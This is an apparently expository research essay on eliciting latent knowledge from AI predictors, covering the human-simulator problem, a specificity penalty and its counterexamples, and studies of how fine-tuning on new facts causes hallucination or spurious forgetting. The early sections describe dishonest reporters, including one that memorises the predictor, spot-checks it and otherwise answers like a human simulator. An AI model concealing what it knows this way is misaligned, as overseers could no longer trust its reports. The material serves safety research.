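The person works out how likely each course of events is, given the observations, and answers from that. The probabilities $P$ are the person's own, and the formula does not include the AI's internal state. As long as the predictor still predicts the same footage, changes to its internal state don't affect this answer.

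In the toy network, the prediction returned to exactly 1 after joint training settled, but the latent state on that input had shrunk from 1 to 0.78, and $a$ had grown to compensate. If developers had earlier trained a correct reporter with a weight of 1 and set it aside, it would now give 0.78 rather than 1. A reporter that read the prediction instead of the latent state would still give 1.

The simulator has this advantage only if it can get the predicted footage from the predictor, either from its output or through the part of the network that produces it. A simulator that had learned its own way to decode footage from the latent state would break along with the translator. Christiano and colleagues allow for this by considering only changes that leave the representation of the video alone. In a language model that uses the same weights for predicting and answering, both tasks can use the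 usual route to the predicted text.

Steady change in the predictor therefore puts the direct translator at a disadvantage, because the translator has to relearn how to interpret some of the predictor's features while the simulator's task stays the same. This is an inference, and its practical importance depends on how much fine-tuning rearranges the features that honest answers use. A change confined to features that are irrelevant to every question would do no harm.

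### The specificity penalty

Christiano and colleagues use the same dependence for the opposite purpose. A direct translator works with few predictors and a human simulator works with many, so they propose penalising a reporter according to the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. They call this property specificity.

Counting predictors is impractical, so their pseudocode estimates the number by how hard it is to find a simple predictor that fits. For a candidate predictor with weights $\theta$, the procedure generates a latent state and some imagined footage, has a person ask a question about the footage, and takes the reporter's answer. Let $C(\theta,\phi)$ be the average penalty the person gives these answers, where $\phi$ stands for the reporter's weights. The search starts from the real predictor, $\theta_{\text{pred}}$, and looks for an alternative, $\theta_{\text{alt}}$,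 that minimises

$$L(\theta) = C(\theta,\phi) + \lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The squared size of the weights is a rough measure of complexity. The reporter's penalty is then

$$L(\theta_{\text{pred}}) - L(\theta_{\text{alt}}) + \lVert\phi\rVert^2.$$

A human simulator gives plausible answers with almost any predictor that can generate footage, so the search finds a very simple alternative predictor and the penalty is large. A direct translator works only with predictors that arrange their variables in the expected way, so any alternative must keep much of the real predictor's structure. This leaves less room to simplify the predictor, which makes the penalty smaller.

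The idea behind this is that the direct translator's parameters can do two jobs. A description of how human concepts appear in the predictor is also a partial description of the predictor. Some invented numbers show how that could help. Say the predictor takes 1,000,000 bits to describe, the direct translator 50,000 and the human simulator 10,000. On complexity alone the simulator wins. But suppose the translator also pins down 45,000 bits of the predictor, while the simulator pins down almost none. Counting the reporter together with whatever it leaves undetermined, the translator costs

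$$50{,}000 + (1{,}000{,}000 - 45{,}000) = 1{,}005{,}000\ \text{bits},$$

and the simulator costs about 1,010,000.

The structure of this algorithm comes from Christiano's earlier design, in which the honest head helps determine the network's model of people. In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, he described the aim as letting the complexity of honest answering "pay for itself". The specificity penalty applies the same idea to the predictor.

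A dishonest reporter can earn the best possible score for specificity by memorising the predictor. Before answering, it makes a random spot check on the predictor's internals. If they match what it has stored, it answers as a human simulator would; otherwise it answers nonsense. The reporter therefore works with only one predictor, and the check takes very little computation.

Its only drawback is the parameters needed to store the description. Christiano and colleagues insist that the penalties on specificity and complexity carry equal weight, presumably because memorising a bit then raises one penalty as much as it lowers the other. But equal weights don't help when the predictor is simple to describe but hard to translate. In the invented example, a predictor of only 5,000 bits leaves the direct translator almost nothing to save. The direct translator's penalty is at least 50,000 bits,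 while the human simulator's is at most 15,000.

Such a predictor is possible because a few rules can govern an enormous number of parts. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to three short rules. People in that world would talk about objects, which are patterns of cells. A direct translator has to store the pattern for each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern. A human simulator needs a description of how the objects behave, which grows more slowly. If the objects are big enough, the human simulator is simpler than the direct translator, while the rules of the world stay the same length.

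A realistic predictor also has to describe the initial state of its world, including people and their psychology, so it can't be as simple as the laws of physics. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this is enough to make the penalty work, but they don't consider the matter settled. They think the penalty shows significant promise when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which they say appears to be the typical case.

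They also mention two technical weaknesses. A reporter could lower its penalty by making the search for an alternative predictor intractable. And the simplest predictor that fits a reporter may be one that predicts with certainty that nothing interesting ever happens. To rule that out, the questions would have to test the probability the predictor assigns to one event given another.

Two entrants in the prize contest tried to strengthen the penalty by applying it to any reporter that could easily be adapted to work with many predictors. The Alignment Research Center replied that the memorising reporter could be obfuscated, or scrambled, so thoroughly that adapting it would be as hard as learning a human simulator from scratch. The scrambled reporter could still be simpler than the direct translator.

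All of this assumes that the real predictor stays fixed. If the optimiser can also change $\theta_{\text{pred}}$, it can lower the penalty much more easily by moving the real predictor towards the alternative. The difference between them then disappears whichever reporter it is training. The predictor loses whatever knowledge the reporter's answers don't require, and may end up close to the one that is certain nothing interesting ever happens. Only the prediction loss counteracts this, and only weakly for rare facts. The penalty would then destroy knowledge and make the reporter look honest about what was left. Christiano and colleagues don't consider this case, since their penalty applies to the reporter.

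### Can the reporter adapt as the predictor moves?

Joint training updates the reporter at every step, so the reporter can adapt as the predictor changes. In the toy network, a correct reporter would only have to raise its weight from 1 to 1.28 to read the new latent state accurately. If the predictor changes gradually, adjustments of this size might be enough to keep the reporter honest.

Several prizewinners in the contest built a proposal on this idea. They would train a series of predictors, $M_1, M_2, \dots, M_N$, each slightly more complex than the one before, with a reporter for each. Training would keep the difference between successive reporters simple, without requiring the last reporter to be simple. For a basic enough predictor, direct translation may be the easiest way to answer questions, so the first reporter could be honest. At each later step, training could either repair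 the translation or switch to human simulation. Switching always adds at least a fixed amount of complexity, and if the steps are small enough, repairing adds less. The Alignment Research Center connects the proposal to an optimistic view common among machine learning researchers, that a system that learns honesty early will stay honest because only small updates are needed to preserve it.

The Center's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of modelling the world. A predictor of the Game of Life, for example, can track individual cells or gliders, small patterns that travel diagonally across the grid. There may be no sensible halfway point between the two methods, but a predictor can change smoothly from one to the other by averaging their predictions, with the new method's share starting near zero. The direct translator then needs a second dictionary for the new method,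 even while that method contributes almost nothing. If that dictionary is more complex than a human simulator, it is simpler to add a simulator for the new part. The resulting reporter is honest about facts stored in the old form but not about those stored in the new one.

One possible reply is that a predictor with two methods would benefit from passing information between them, so it may build an internal translation that the reporter could use. The Alignment Research Center answers that translation in these cases is more complex than either method, so putting the same effort into improving the new method until it replaced the old one would help the predictor more.

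Fine-tuning an existing language model is probably more favorable to the optimistic view than the contest's series of predictors, because it usually makes modest changes to a model that has already learned most of what it will know. But the reporter can correct how it translates the model's representations only where training supplies correct answers. If fine-tuning changes how the model represents camera tampering and no training question covers tampering, the reporter has no training signal to adapt to the change. And when the labels are wrong, adapting to them makes the reporter worse.

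So a conditional guarantee still holds despite this objection. If the reporter starts as a direct translator, if correctly answered questions cover the concepts whose representations change, and if every repair is simpler than a switch to simulation, then training that prefers the simplest change will leave a direct translator of the current predictor. This guarantee does not cover knowledge that the predictor has lost. It also fails the first time that switching to simulation is simpler than repairing the translator.

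### Is honesty about new beliefs enough?

The other objection is that the model's beliefs have changed but it is still honest. If fine-tuning makes a model believe that the diamond is safe, and the model then says so, it is reporting what it believes. The definition of honesty that Friedl and colleagues use, like the success conditions in the 2021 report, refers to the finished model.

The objection is right as a matter of definition. A reporter can still directly translate the finished predictor, however much the predictor's knowledge has changed, and a reporter that does so can rightly be called honest. The change in beliefs doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to know whether the finished model conceals anything.

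However, the objection excuses a fine-tuned model's wrong answer only if fine-tuning really changed the model's prediction as well. When the toy network trained on both outputs, it reached $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, so it still predicted the jeweller's discovery while answering "still there". When it trained on the wrong label alone, its prediction and its answer moved towards the same mistake. After enough steps they agreed, so on that one input the corrupted network looks more honest than the one trained on both outputs.

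Developers often also want to find out what a particular model knows. They might fine-tune a copy to answer questions and keep using the original to predict or choose actions. If the copy is perfectly honest, its answers show what the copy believes. To draw a conclusion about the original, developers need evidence that the fine-tuning left the relevant knowledge unchanged, and the copy's honesty isn't evidence of that.

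Using the fine-tuned model for everything removes the gap between copy and original, but it doesn't protect the diamond. The people guarding the SmartVault wanted to ask about tampering because the predictor might have detected something they had missed. If their mistaken labels train it to miss the same thing, it will honestly report that nothing is wrong, and they will approve the plan. The guarantee that the finished model won't conceal what it knows still holds. Guaranteeing that its answers will include everything the original predictor knew also requires that this knowledge survive the training.

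## Controlled experiments on fine-tuning with unfamiliar facts

A wrong label changed a belief in the toy network, but correct labels can also do damage. If a model doesn't know the answer to a training question, fine-tuning has to teach it a new fact. Several research groups have measured how this affects the facts the model could already state. In most of their experiments, they train every weight of a language model on short questions and answers, which changes the predictor, and then test the model on other questions it used to get right.

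### Sorting facts by what the model can already answer

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design that later studies adapted. The researchers wanted to vary how many of the training facts were new to a model, so they first needed a way to identify the new ones.

In their method, SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), the researchers question the model repeatedly before fine-tuning. They used a mid-sized version of PaLM 2, a Google base model. Each prompt began with four solved questions of the same kind to show the model the format, and the researchers used ten different sets of four. With each set, the model gave one greedy answer, which takes the most probable token at every step, and 16 sampled answers, which sometimes take a less probable one. The researchers used the resulting 170 answers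 per question to sort the facts into four categories.

| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Not considered | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Not considered | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | Some correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
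| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset of questions built from entries in the Wikidata database. For PaLM 2, 24% of the facts were HighlyKnown, 23% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 36% Unknown. The first three categories count as known.

The Unknown label was fairly accurate. After fine-tuning on other facts, the model never got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right. An answer had to match the expected one exactly to count as correct, but when the researchers read 100 answers that had failed to match, 90 were wrong. They had also considered using invented facts, which would certainly be new, but decided against it because teaching a model that Barack Obama was born in London, for example, would overwrite an old fact as well as add a new one.

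### What learning the unknown facts cost

In each run, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 6,142 questions covering 12 kinds of fact for 50 epochs, or passes through the training data. Across runs, they varied the share of questions whose answers the model didn't already know from none to all. The test questions shared no entities, such as people or places, with the training questions, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned before fine-tuning.

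The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to give answers it already knew. Test accuracy usually peaked after five to ten epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy. By the end of training, the model had memorised all the training examples. Runs with more unknown facts had lost more accuracy by then, while runs with the unknown facts removed had hardly lost any.

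The researchers fitted a linear formula to the results from every epoch:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}.$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. For a training set that is half unknown, it predicts 40.6% accuracy when the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% when it has learned them all. Measured accuracy was 43.0% at its peak and 38.8% at the end, so the formula is about 2.4 points too low both times but predicts the 4.2-point drop almost exactly.

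These percentages are low because about a third of the test questions were about unknown facts. The damage is easier to see on HighlyKnown questions alone. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown questions correctly at its peak and 55.8% after 50 epochs. A model trained only on MaybeKnown facts still got 97.5% of them right at the end.

Stopping early avoids most of this, but it requires a good test set to determine when to stop. Gekhman and colleagues warn that early stopping may work less well when a model is learning many tasks with different best stopping points.

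The choice of known facts also mattered. Peak accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions was 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown facts and 69.9% after training on other MaybeKnown facts. Neither training set contained the facts in the test, so the higher score presumably came from learning to use stored knowledge, which is a change in reporting that developers want.

Accuracy also fell, though by less, on kinds of question that were absent from training. It dropped by up to 6 points on seven further relations, such as who founded an organisation, compared with up to 14 on the 12 trained relations. For the seven further relations, the same formula had coefficients of 3.2 and −3.0. All of these results come from one model.

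### The same training with and without new facts

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) simplified the design by keeping only HighlyKnown and Unknown facts. They trained the model on 8,000 of each and tested it on held-out HighlyKnown facts, so a falling score directly measures hallucination caused by fine-tuning. Their main model was Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and the questions covered four relations, including capitals and the countries that places belong to.

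In the first one or two epochs, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. Then it began to learn the unknown facts, and held-out accuracy fell to 78%, levelling off once the model had learned them. When the researchers trained on the known facts alone, held-out accuracy stayed at about 96%. So in this experiment the loss came from learning new facts, not from fine-tuning itself.

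Two larger models, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, showed the same pattern. They ended at 85–86% when fine-tuning included the unknown facts and 95–97% when it did not. Performance dropped more on facts that a model had known less firmly. On MaybeKnown questions, it fell by about 21 points for the small model and 18–19 for the larger ones.

Kaplan and colleagues then trained only some of the weights. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. According to earlier research, the feed-forward layers store much of a model's factual knowledge. The table shows the small model's accuracy after training each type of layer with the other frozen.

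| Weights trained | Unknown facts, trained | Known facts, trained | Known facts, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All, without unknown facts | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Training the attention layers taught the model the format but almost none of the new facts, and the model kept the old facts. Training the feed-forward layers gave nearly the same result as training everything. Training smaller parts of the feed-forward layers gave results in between. With one part trained, the model learned 24.2% of the new facts and kept 88.3% of the held-out ones, while with another it learned 8.6% and kept 91.8%.

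Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how many new facts the model learns, regardless of which weights it uses. That fits the large differences in their data but not all the small ones. Two of the individual attention components learned only about 0.5% of the new facts but scored 90.1% on the held-out facts, lower than the feed-forward part, which learned 8.6% of the new facts. This may be because the two attention components had also learned the format less well.

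In an appendix on the larger models, Kaplan and colleagues write that training the whole attention block isn't enough to prevent forgetting, and that only training a single component of it is. In their figures for the small model, training the whole block works as well as training any single component, so it's unclear how far the small-model result applies to larger models.

Freezing the feed-forward layers looks attractive for eliciting knowledge, because training a reporter doesn't require teaching the predictor new facts. But the predictor still changes, because the attention weights do.

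### Keeping the model's outputs close to an earlier copy

Some developers do want a model to learn new facts without losing old ones. For them, Kaplan and colleagues tested self-distillation, which trains a model while penalising it for drifting away from an earlier version of itself. They first train for one epoch on known facts alone, so that the model learns the format. They freeze a copy of the result as the teacher and continue training the model on known and unknown facts together. The loss on each training example is

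$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda D,\qquad D = \frac{\tau^2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}(p_j\,\|\,q_j).$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, $D$ is the penalty for drifting, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. At each of the example's $n$ token positions, the teacher gives every possible token a probability, and $p_j$ is the full list at position $j$. $q_j$ is the model's list, and KL measures how far it is from the teacher's. Both models compute their probabilities from scores, which they first divide by a temperature, $\tau$. Kaplan and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$. A temperature below 1 increases the differences between scores, so the penalty depends mostly on the most likely tokens.

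With this penalty, held-out accuracy ended at 90.8%, about 2 points below its peak, and the model still learned 93.4% of the unknown facts. The penalty compares the two models' outputs only on the training questions, never on the held-out ones. On the training questions, learning an unknown fact requires the model's output to differ from the teacher's. The model learned new facts more slowly with a stronger penalty and forgot more of the old facts with a weaker one.

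Methods that limit changes to the weights instead helped much less. Low-rank adapters, which freeze the base weights, ended at 81–83% on the held-out facts, only slightly above the 78% of ordinary fine-tuning. A penalty on the distance between the new and old weights ended at 81%. The most likely tokens seem to be the important ones to hold steady. In a separate experiment with invented place names, restricting the comparison to the teacher's top 76 tokens worked about as well as using the whole vocabulary, while comparing 76 random tokens had no effect.

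The researchers also fine-tuned the small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses in which facts come up only in passing. They measured the model's knowledge with 229 HighlyKnown questions and the quality of its responses with AlpacaEval, in which a larger model compares them with reference answers.

| Training | Preferred by the judge | Known facts correct at the end |
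|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Kaplan and colleagues report that ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores by 7.4 points, but they measure from the highest score that any run reached. Measured from the base model's score, the drop is 2.6 points, or about six questions. The controlled experiments also found a drop, but this result is weak evidence of how much ordinary instruction training damages a model's knowledge. The judge's preferences also varied by a point or two between runs, so self-distillation's small lead is little evidence that it works better than ordinary fine-tuning.

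### A learned habit of answering

Kaplan and colleagues consider three explanations for why learning where one town is would make a model forget where another is. The first is that training on answers it has no basis for gets the model into the habit of producing an answer whether or not it knows one.

Gekhman and colleagues credit this conjecture to several people, including John Schulman and Leo Gao. Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised it in a 2023 talk at Berkeley on reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Gao wrote about it on the Alignment Forum in 2021. Gekhman and colleagues think their results on untrained relations support it, because questions about where things are have no obvious factual connection to questions about who founded them.

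In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2025, first released in 2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues found that when a fine-tuned model is asked a question outside its knowledge, its wrong answer tends to resemble the answers paired with unfamiliar questions in training. An earlier version of the abstract describes the model as falling back on a "hedged" prediction as questions become less familiar. If the unfamiliar training examples all have the answer "I don't know", the model learns to give that answer instead.

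The same problem affects reinforcement learning when the model that scores the answers hallucinates. Kang and colleagues controlled how their scoring models err on unfamiliar material, which made training more effective at improving the factual accuracy of biographies and plot summaries.

These findings mainly concern questions the model could never answer, but in the experiments on held-out facts, the model also starts to get familiar questions wrong. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, offer a version of the habit explanation that covers these errors too. They prove, in a theoretical model, that training on little-known facts can teach a model to ignore the name in a question and give a generic, plausible answer, even though it still stores the right one. In their experiments with two 7-billion-parameter models, fine-tuning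 on lesser-known facts left accuracy 5–10% worse than fine-tuning on well-known ones, even though all the training answers were true.

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model answered was then 61.8% both at the peak and after 50 epochs, so the late decline disappeared from that measure. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions at the peak and 55.6% at the end. It therefore got about 36% of all questions right at the peak, compared with 43% for the model trained on the real answers. It evidently responded "I don't know" to some questions it could have got right. The experiment doesn't show whether a habit of guessing caused the original decline, because the new label removes both the guessing and the new facts.

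### Limited capacity and interference

The second explanation is that a model has limited room for facts, so new ones push out old ones. The third is interference, in which a new fact disturbs old facts that the model represents in a similar way.

Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on facts about invented places. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They assigned each place to a real country and trained the model on between a thousand and a million of these facts, all of which it learned in every case. Held-out accuracy fell by 39 points after training on a million name-like places, compared with about 4 points for a million identifiers.

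That is strong evidence against limited capacity, since a million facts of either kind should take up similar space. They also need little space for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Picking one country out of 200 takes fewer than 8 bits, so a million answers need under 8 million bits.

The result is weaker evidence against the explanation that fine-tuning teaches a habit of making up answers. Training on identifiers rewards unsupported answers just as much as training on names, so a habit that applied to every question should have done equal harm in both cases. But a model could learn to make up countries for strings of random characters without doing so for places that look real. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that a purely behavioural explanation is hard to reconcile with the difference, and note that the explanations don't exclude one another.

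Their best evidence for interference comes from varying how closely the invented names resembled real ones. They replaced one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of random identifiers, and measured the cosine similarity between the base model's representations of the four kinds of name and its representations of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 when two representations point in the same direction.

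| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Loss after 10,000 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The similarities existed before fine-tuning, and they predict the order of the losses exactly. In another test, the kind of answer made hardly any difference. After fine-tuning on a million facts, the loss was 38–41 points for name-like places and about 4 points for identifiers, whether the answers were real countries, invented countries or random labels.

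A simple model of memory explains why similarity might matter. Suppose the network stores facts in one matrix, $W$, which links a representation of each subject, $k_x$, to an output direction for its answer, $u_y$. The score for answer $y$ to a question about $x$ is $s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$, and the highest score wins. One training step on a new subject $x_j$ with answer $a_j$ changes the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject $x_h$ by

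$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j\rangle\,\langle k_{x_j}, k_{x_h}\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}_j$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects.

As an invented example, suppose the model scores Italy at 5 and Greece at 4 for Milan. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece adds 2 to Greece's score for Bergadena. If Milan's overlap with Bergadena is 0.7, Greece gains 1.4 for Milan and overtakes Italy. If the overlap is 0.05, Greece gains 0.1 and Italy stays ahead.

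For many new facts, Kaplan and colleagues derive that the chance of forgetting rises with the learning rate and with the sum of the squared overlaps, and falls with the right answer's original lead. The measured similarities, taken at face value, don't fit this well. A million identifiers would have a sum of at least $0.45^2 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 200{,}000$, about 40 times the roughly 5,000 that the same calculation gives for 10,000 name-like places, yet the identifiers did less harm. Raw similarities probably overstate the overlap that matters, because a language model's internal representations tend to be similar whatever they represent. Kaplan and colleagues present their model as qualitative, and it orders the four kinds of name correctly when their numbers are equal.

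They also tracked how far the representations of held-out places at a middle layer moved during training. In every run, these representations shifted by about 5% in the first epoch, as the model learned the format. The shift then grew to about 11% when the model trained on name-like places, but stayed near 5% with random identifiers and when the model learned name-like places with self-distillation.

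### Kinds of fact and kinds of task

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked which other questions a model answers worse when it learns new facts. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model the details of 2,000 of these people through continued pretraining. They used half of those 2,000 as the source of known facts for fine-tuning and the other half for testing. The unknown facts came from the remaining 1,000 people.

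The researchers fine-tuned on questions about all four attributes, using known people, and then repeated the training with unknown people for one attribute. Accuracy on that attribute for the test people fell by about 29 points on average. For birth years, it fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. Accuracy fell by only about 1.5 points on average for the other three attributes, and by about 3.5 points on a set of real questions from Wikidata. The drop was probably smaller for the other attributes than for the real questions because the model was still training on known examples of those attributes.

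Known examples also protected the affected attribute itself. Replacing a growing share of its examples with ones about unknown people reduced accuracy only slightly at first, with a sharp drop only when unknown people dominated. When the researchers removed all known examples of that attribute, even a few unknown ones caused severe losses. This suggests that a developer training a reporter can't judge the risk well from the overall share of unfamiliar questions. A small group of questions on a subject where the model knows none of the answers could do more harm than a larger number spread among familiar ones.

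Dang and colleagues trained for three epochs by default, and for 20 when they wanted the model to learn most of the new facts. If the model had learned few of them after three epochs, it lost many of its old answers without gaining many new ones. That is better explained by the model learning to guess than by new facts crowding out old ones. It also differs from earlier results. Gekhman and colleagues found that unknown examples did no harm until the model learned them, although they usually mixed those examples with known ones of the same kind.

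The study also included twelve tasks that required the model to recall a fact and then reason with it, such as saying whether someone's birth year is odd. Training on one of these tasks with people unknown to the model reduced performance most on that same task. Performance fell more on simple factual questions than on the other reasoning tasks, including those that used the same attribute.

Dang and colleagues suspected that shared wording was responsible, so they wrote variants of each task. The table gives the average loss on each variant after the model trained on the original task with unknown people.

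| Variant | Shared tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The original task | 100% | 25.6 points |
| Same meaning, similar wording | 97% | 18.8 points |
| Different meaning, similar wording | 89% | 16.6 points |
| Same meaning, different wording | 62% | 6.7 points |
| Different meaning, different wording | 52% | 5.9 points |

Wording made much more difference than meaning. This result is compatible with the findings of Kaplan and colleagues, who kept the question fixed and varied the name. If the model's representation of a subject depends on both its name and the surrounding question, similarity in either could spread the damage.

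Dang and colleagues suggest that the model loses accuracy because it attends less to the person's name. After training on unknown people, the model gave the name less weight when it produced an answer, and larger drops in attention generally went with larger losses in accuracy. They then penalised changes in the attention layers' outputs, which reduced the loss in accuracy on the affected attribute and on the real questions. But on the real questions, attention to the name fell further than it had without the penalty, so reduced attention to names can't be the whole explanation.

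### What a fall in accuracy leaves open

The comparison between training with and without unknown facts gives good evidence that learning new facts can make a model answer old questions wrongly. The comparison alone can't show whether the model's knowledge changed or only its reporting, because the score depends only on the answer. Gekhman and colleagues say in a footnote that they count both as hallucinations. Kaplan and colleagues speak of forgetting throughout, but acknowledge that some of the errors may come from damaged recall with the knowledge intact. Their memory model can't separate the two either, because storing a fact and answering with it are the same operation in that model. In the Milan example, Greece could have overtaken Italy even if Italy's score hadn't fallen. The shift in the model's representations also doesn't settle the question. The toy network's latent state moved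 during joint training too, and a reporter could still have read the right answer from it after a small adjustment.

SLiCK's categories have the same limitation, because they also depend on the model's answers. *Gradual Learning* (Li, Fu et al., 2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on MaybeKnown facts alone and then sorted all the facts again. Of the 71,855 facts that had been Unknown, 527 were now HighlyKnown, although the model had not trained on them. Another 3,192 facts had gone from HighlyKnown to WeaklyKnown or Unknown. Chance is an unlikely cause, because no fact changed in either of these ways when the researchers sorted the facts twice without training in between. Li and colleagues suggest that the model worked out some of the new answers from related facts, but it may also have stored some of them before fine-tuning.

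A result from Kaplan and colleagues also points to recall. The small model answered about 15–17% of WeaklyKnown questions correctly before fine-tuning, but only 4–5% after training on HighlyKnown facts alone, even though there were no new facts to interfere. The researchers suggest that training on easily recalled facts made the harder ones less accessible.

The experiments by Dang and colleagues give stronger evidence that much of the knowledge survives. The original and reworded tasks depended on the same facts about the same test people, so a model that had lost those facts should have failed at both. Yet scores fell by an average of 25.6 points on the original tasks and 6.7 on the reworded ones. Lower starting scores on the reworded tasks could explain part of the gap.

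They also trained a model first on only unknown people and then on a small number of known ones, a method they call KnownPatch. When known examples made up a fifth of the training data, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known examples and was well above that of a model trained on the same data in mixed order. The method helped even with attributes that the final known examples didn't cover. Those examples were about other people, so they couldn't have retaught the model the test answers. Where accuracy recovered, the facts must still have been stored.

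## Experiments that test whether forgotten facts are still stored

Retraining a model on other facts can show whether a forgotten answer is still in its weights, but only if the answer can't be inferred from those facts. This is hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the internet, so researchers often train small models from scratch on facts about invented people.

### Models that know only invented people

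*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) uses biographies of invented people. The researchers gave each person a unique name and six random attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer, and put these into sentence templates. Because the attributes are random, a model can't work out one fact about a person from the others. The researchers know every fact they taught the model and can be certain that a new person is new to it. They also kept some templates out of training for each person, so a correct answer in an unfamiliar sentence shows that the model has learned the fact and not just the wording.

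Researchers can also calculate the loss of a model that knows nothing about individuals and gives each attribute value a probability equal to its frequency in the population. With 200 equally common birthplaces, for example, this baseline loss would be $\ln 200 \approx 5.3$ nats. A model with a lower loss must know something about particular people. A model with a higher loss may still know a good deal, because a few confident mistakes can push its loss above the baseline.

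Zucchet and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model on biographies of 64,000 people and then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, its performance on the original people collapsed, while it had learned very little about the new ones. The collapse was worse when fine-tuning introduced more new people. Replay, which mixes old training data into the new, reduced the damage by the end of fine-tuning but did not prevent the early drop. The replayed biographies covered the same people as the test, so some of the benefit may have come from relearning.

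Further training did not cause this harm when the model had already seen the people. One model had seen most of the people in its training data only rarely, and fine-tuning it on those people raised its accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%, with no sudden drop.

Zucchet and colleagues describe much of the old knowledge as erased, but some of their own results suggest otherwise. Accuracy on the people learned earlier stayed above zero even when the loss had risen close to the no-knowledge baseline. When they moved the model from one group of people to the next, performance on an earlier group sometimes fell and then improved again without any replay, which they call intriguing but don't explain. They attribute the damage to changes in the feed-forward layers, because the model's attention patterns hardly changed and a small network with no attention layers showed the same collapse.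 That would explain where the damage occurred, but not whether the old facts are gone.

### Retraining on facts about other people

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "spurious forgetting" and a way to test for it. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about some of them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 people it had never encountered. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in the first 150 of 62,500 steps.

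The researchers saved copies of the model throughout training, retrained each copy for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. The two halves concerned different people, so the retraining could remind the model how to answer such questions without supplying the test answers. Guessing would have helped little, because there were 200 possible birth cities, 300 universities and 100 majors. Accuracy recovered to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the copy from the end of fine-tuning. So when its accuracy was lowest, at about one question in ten, the model still stored almost all of the answers.

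Their formal definition uses three sets of training data that share no knowledge: $D_A$ for the old task, $D_B$ for the new one, and $D_{A'}$ for the retraining. Call the model $M_A$ after it learns the old task, $M_B$ after fine-tuning on $D_B$, and $M_{A'}$ after further fine-tuning on $D_{A'}$. If $L_A(M)$ is a model's expected loss on test questions from the old task, forgetting is spurious when

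$$L_A(M_B) \gg L_A(M_A)\quad\text{and}\quad L_A(M_{A'}) = L_A(M_A).$$

The first condition requires performance to have dropped, and the second requires it to recover completely. Zheng and colleagues write the second condition as the existence of some function that turns $M_B$ into $M_{A'}$. Without the ban on shared knowledge, this function could reload $M_A$, and all forgetting would count as spurious. Their results don't quite satisfy the equality, since performance recovered to 96%. A natural reading is that the model still stored at least the facts that came back, and that the test leaves the other 4% undecided.

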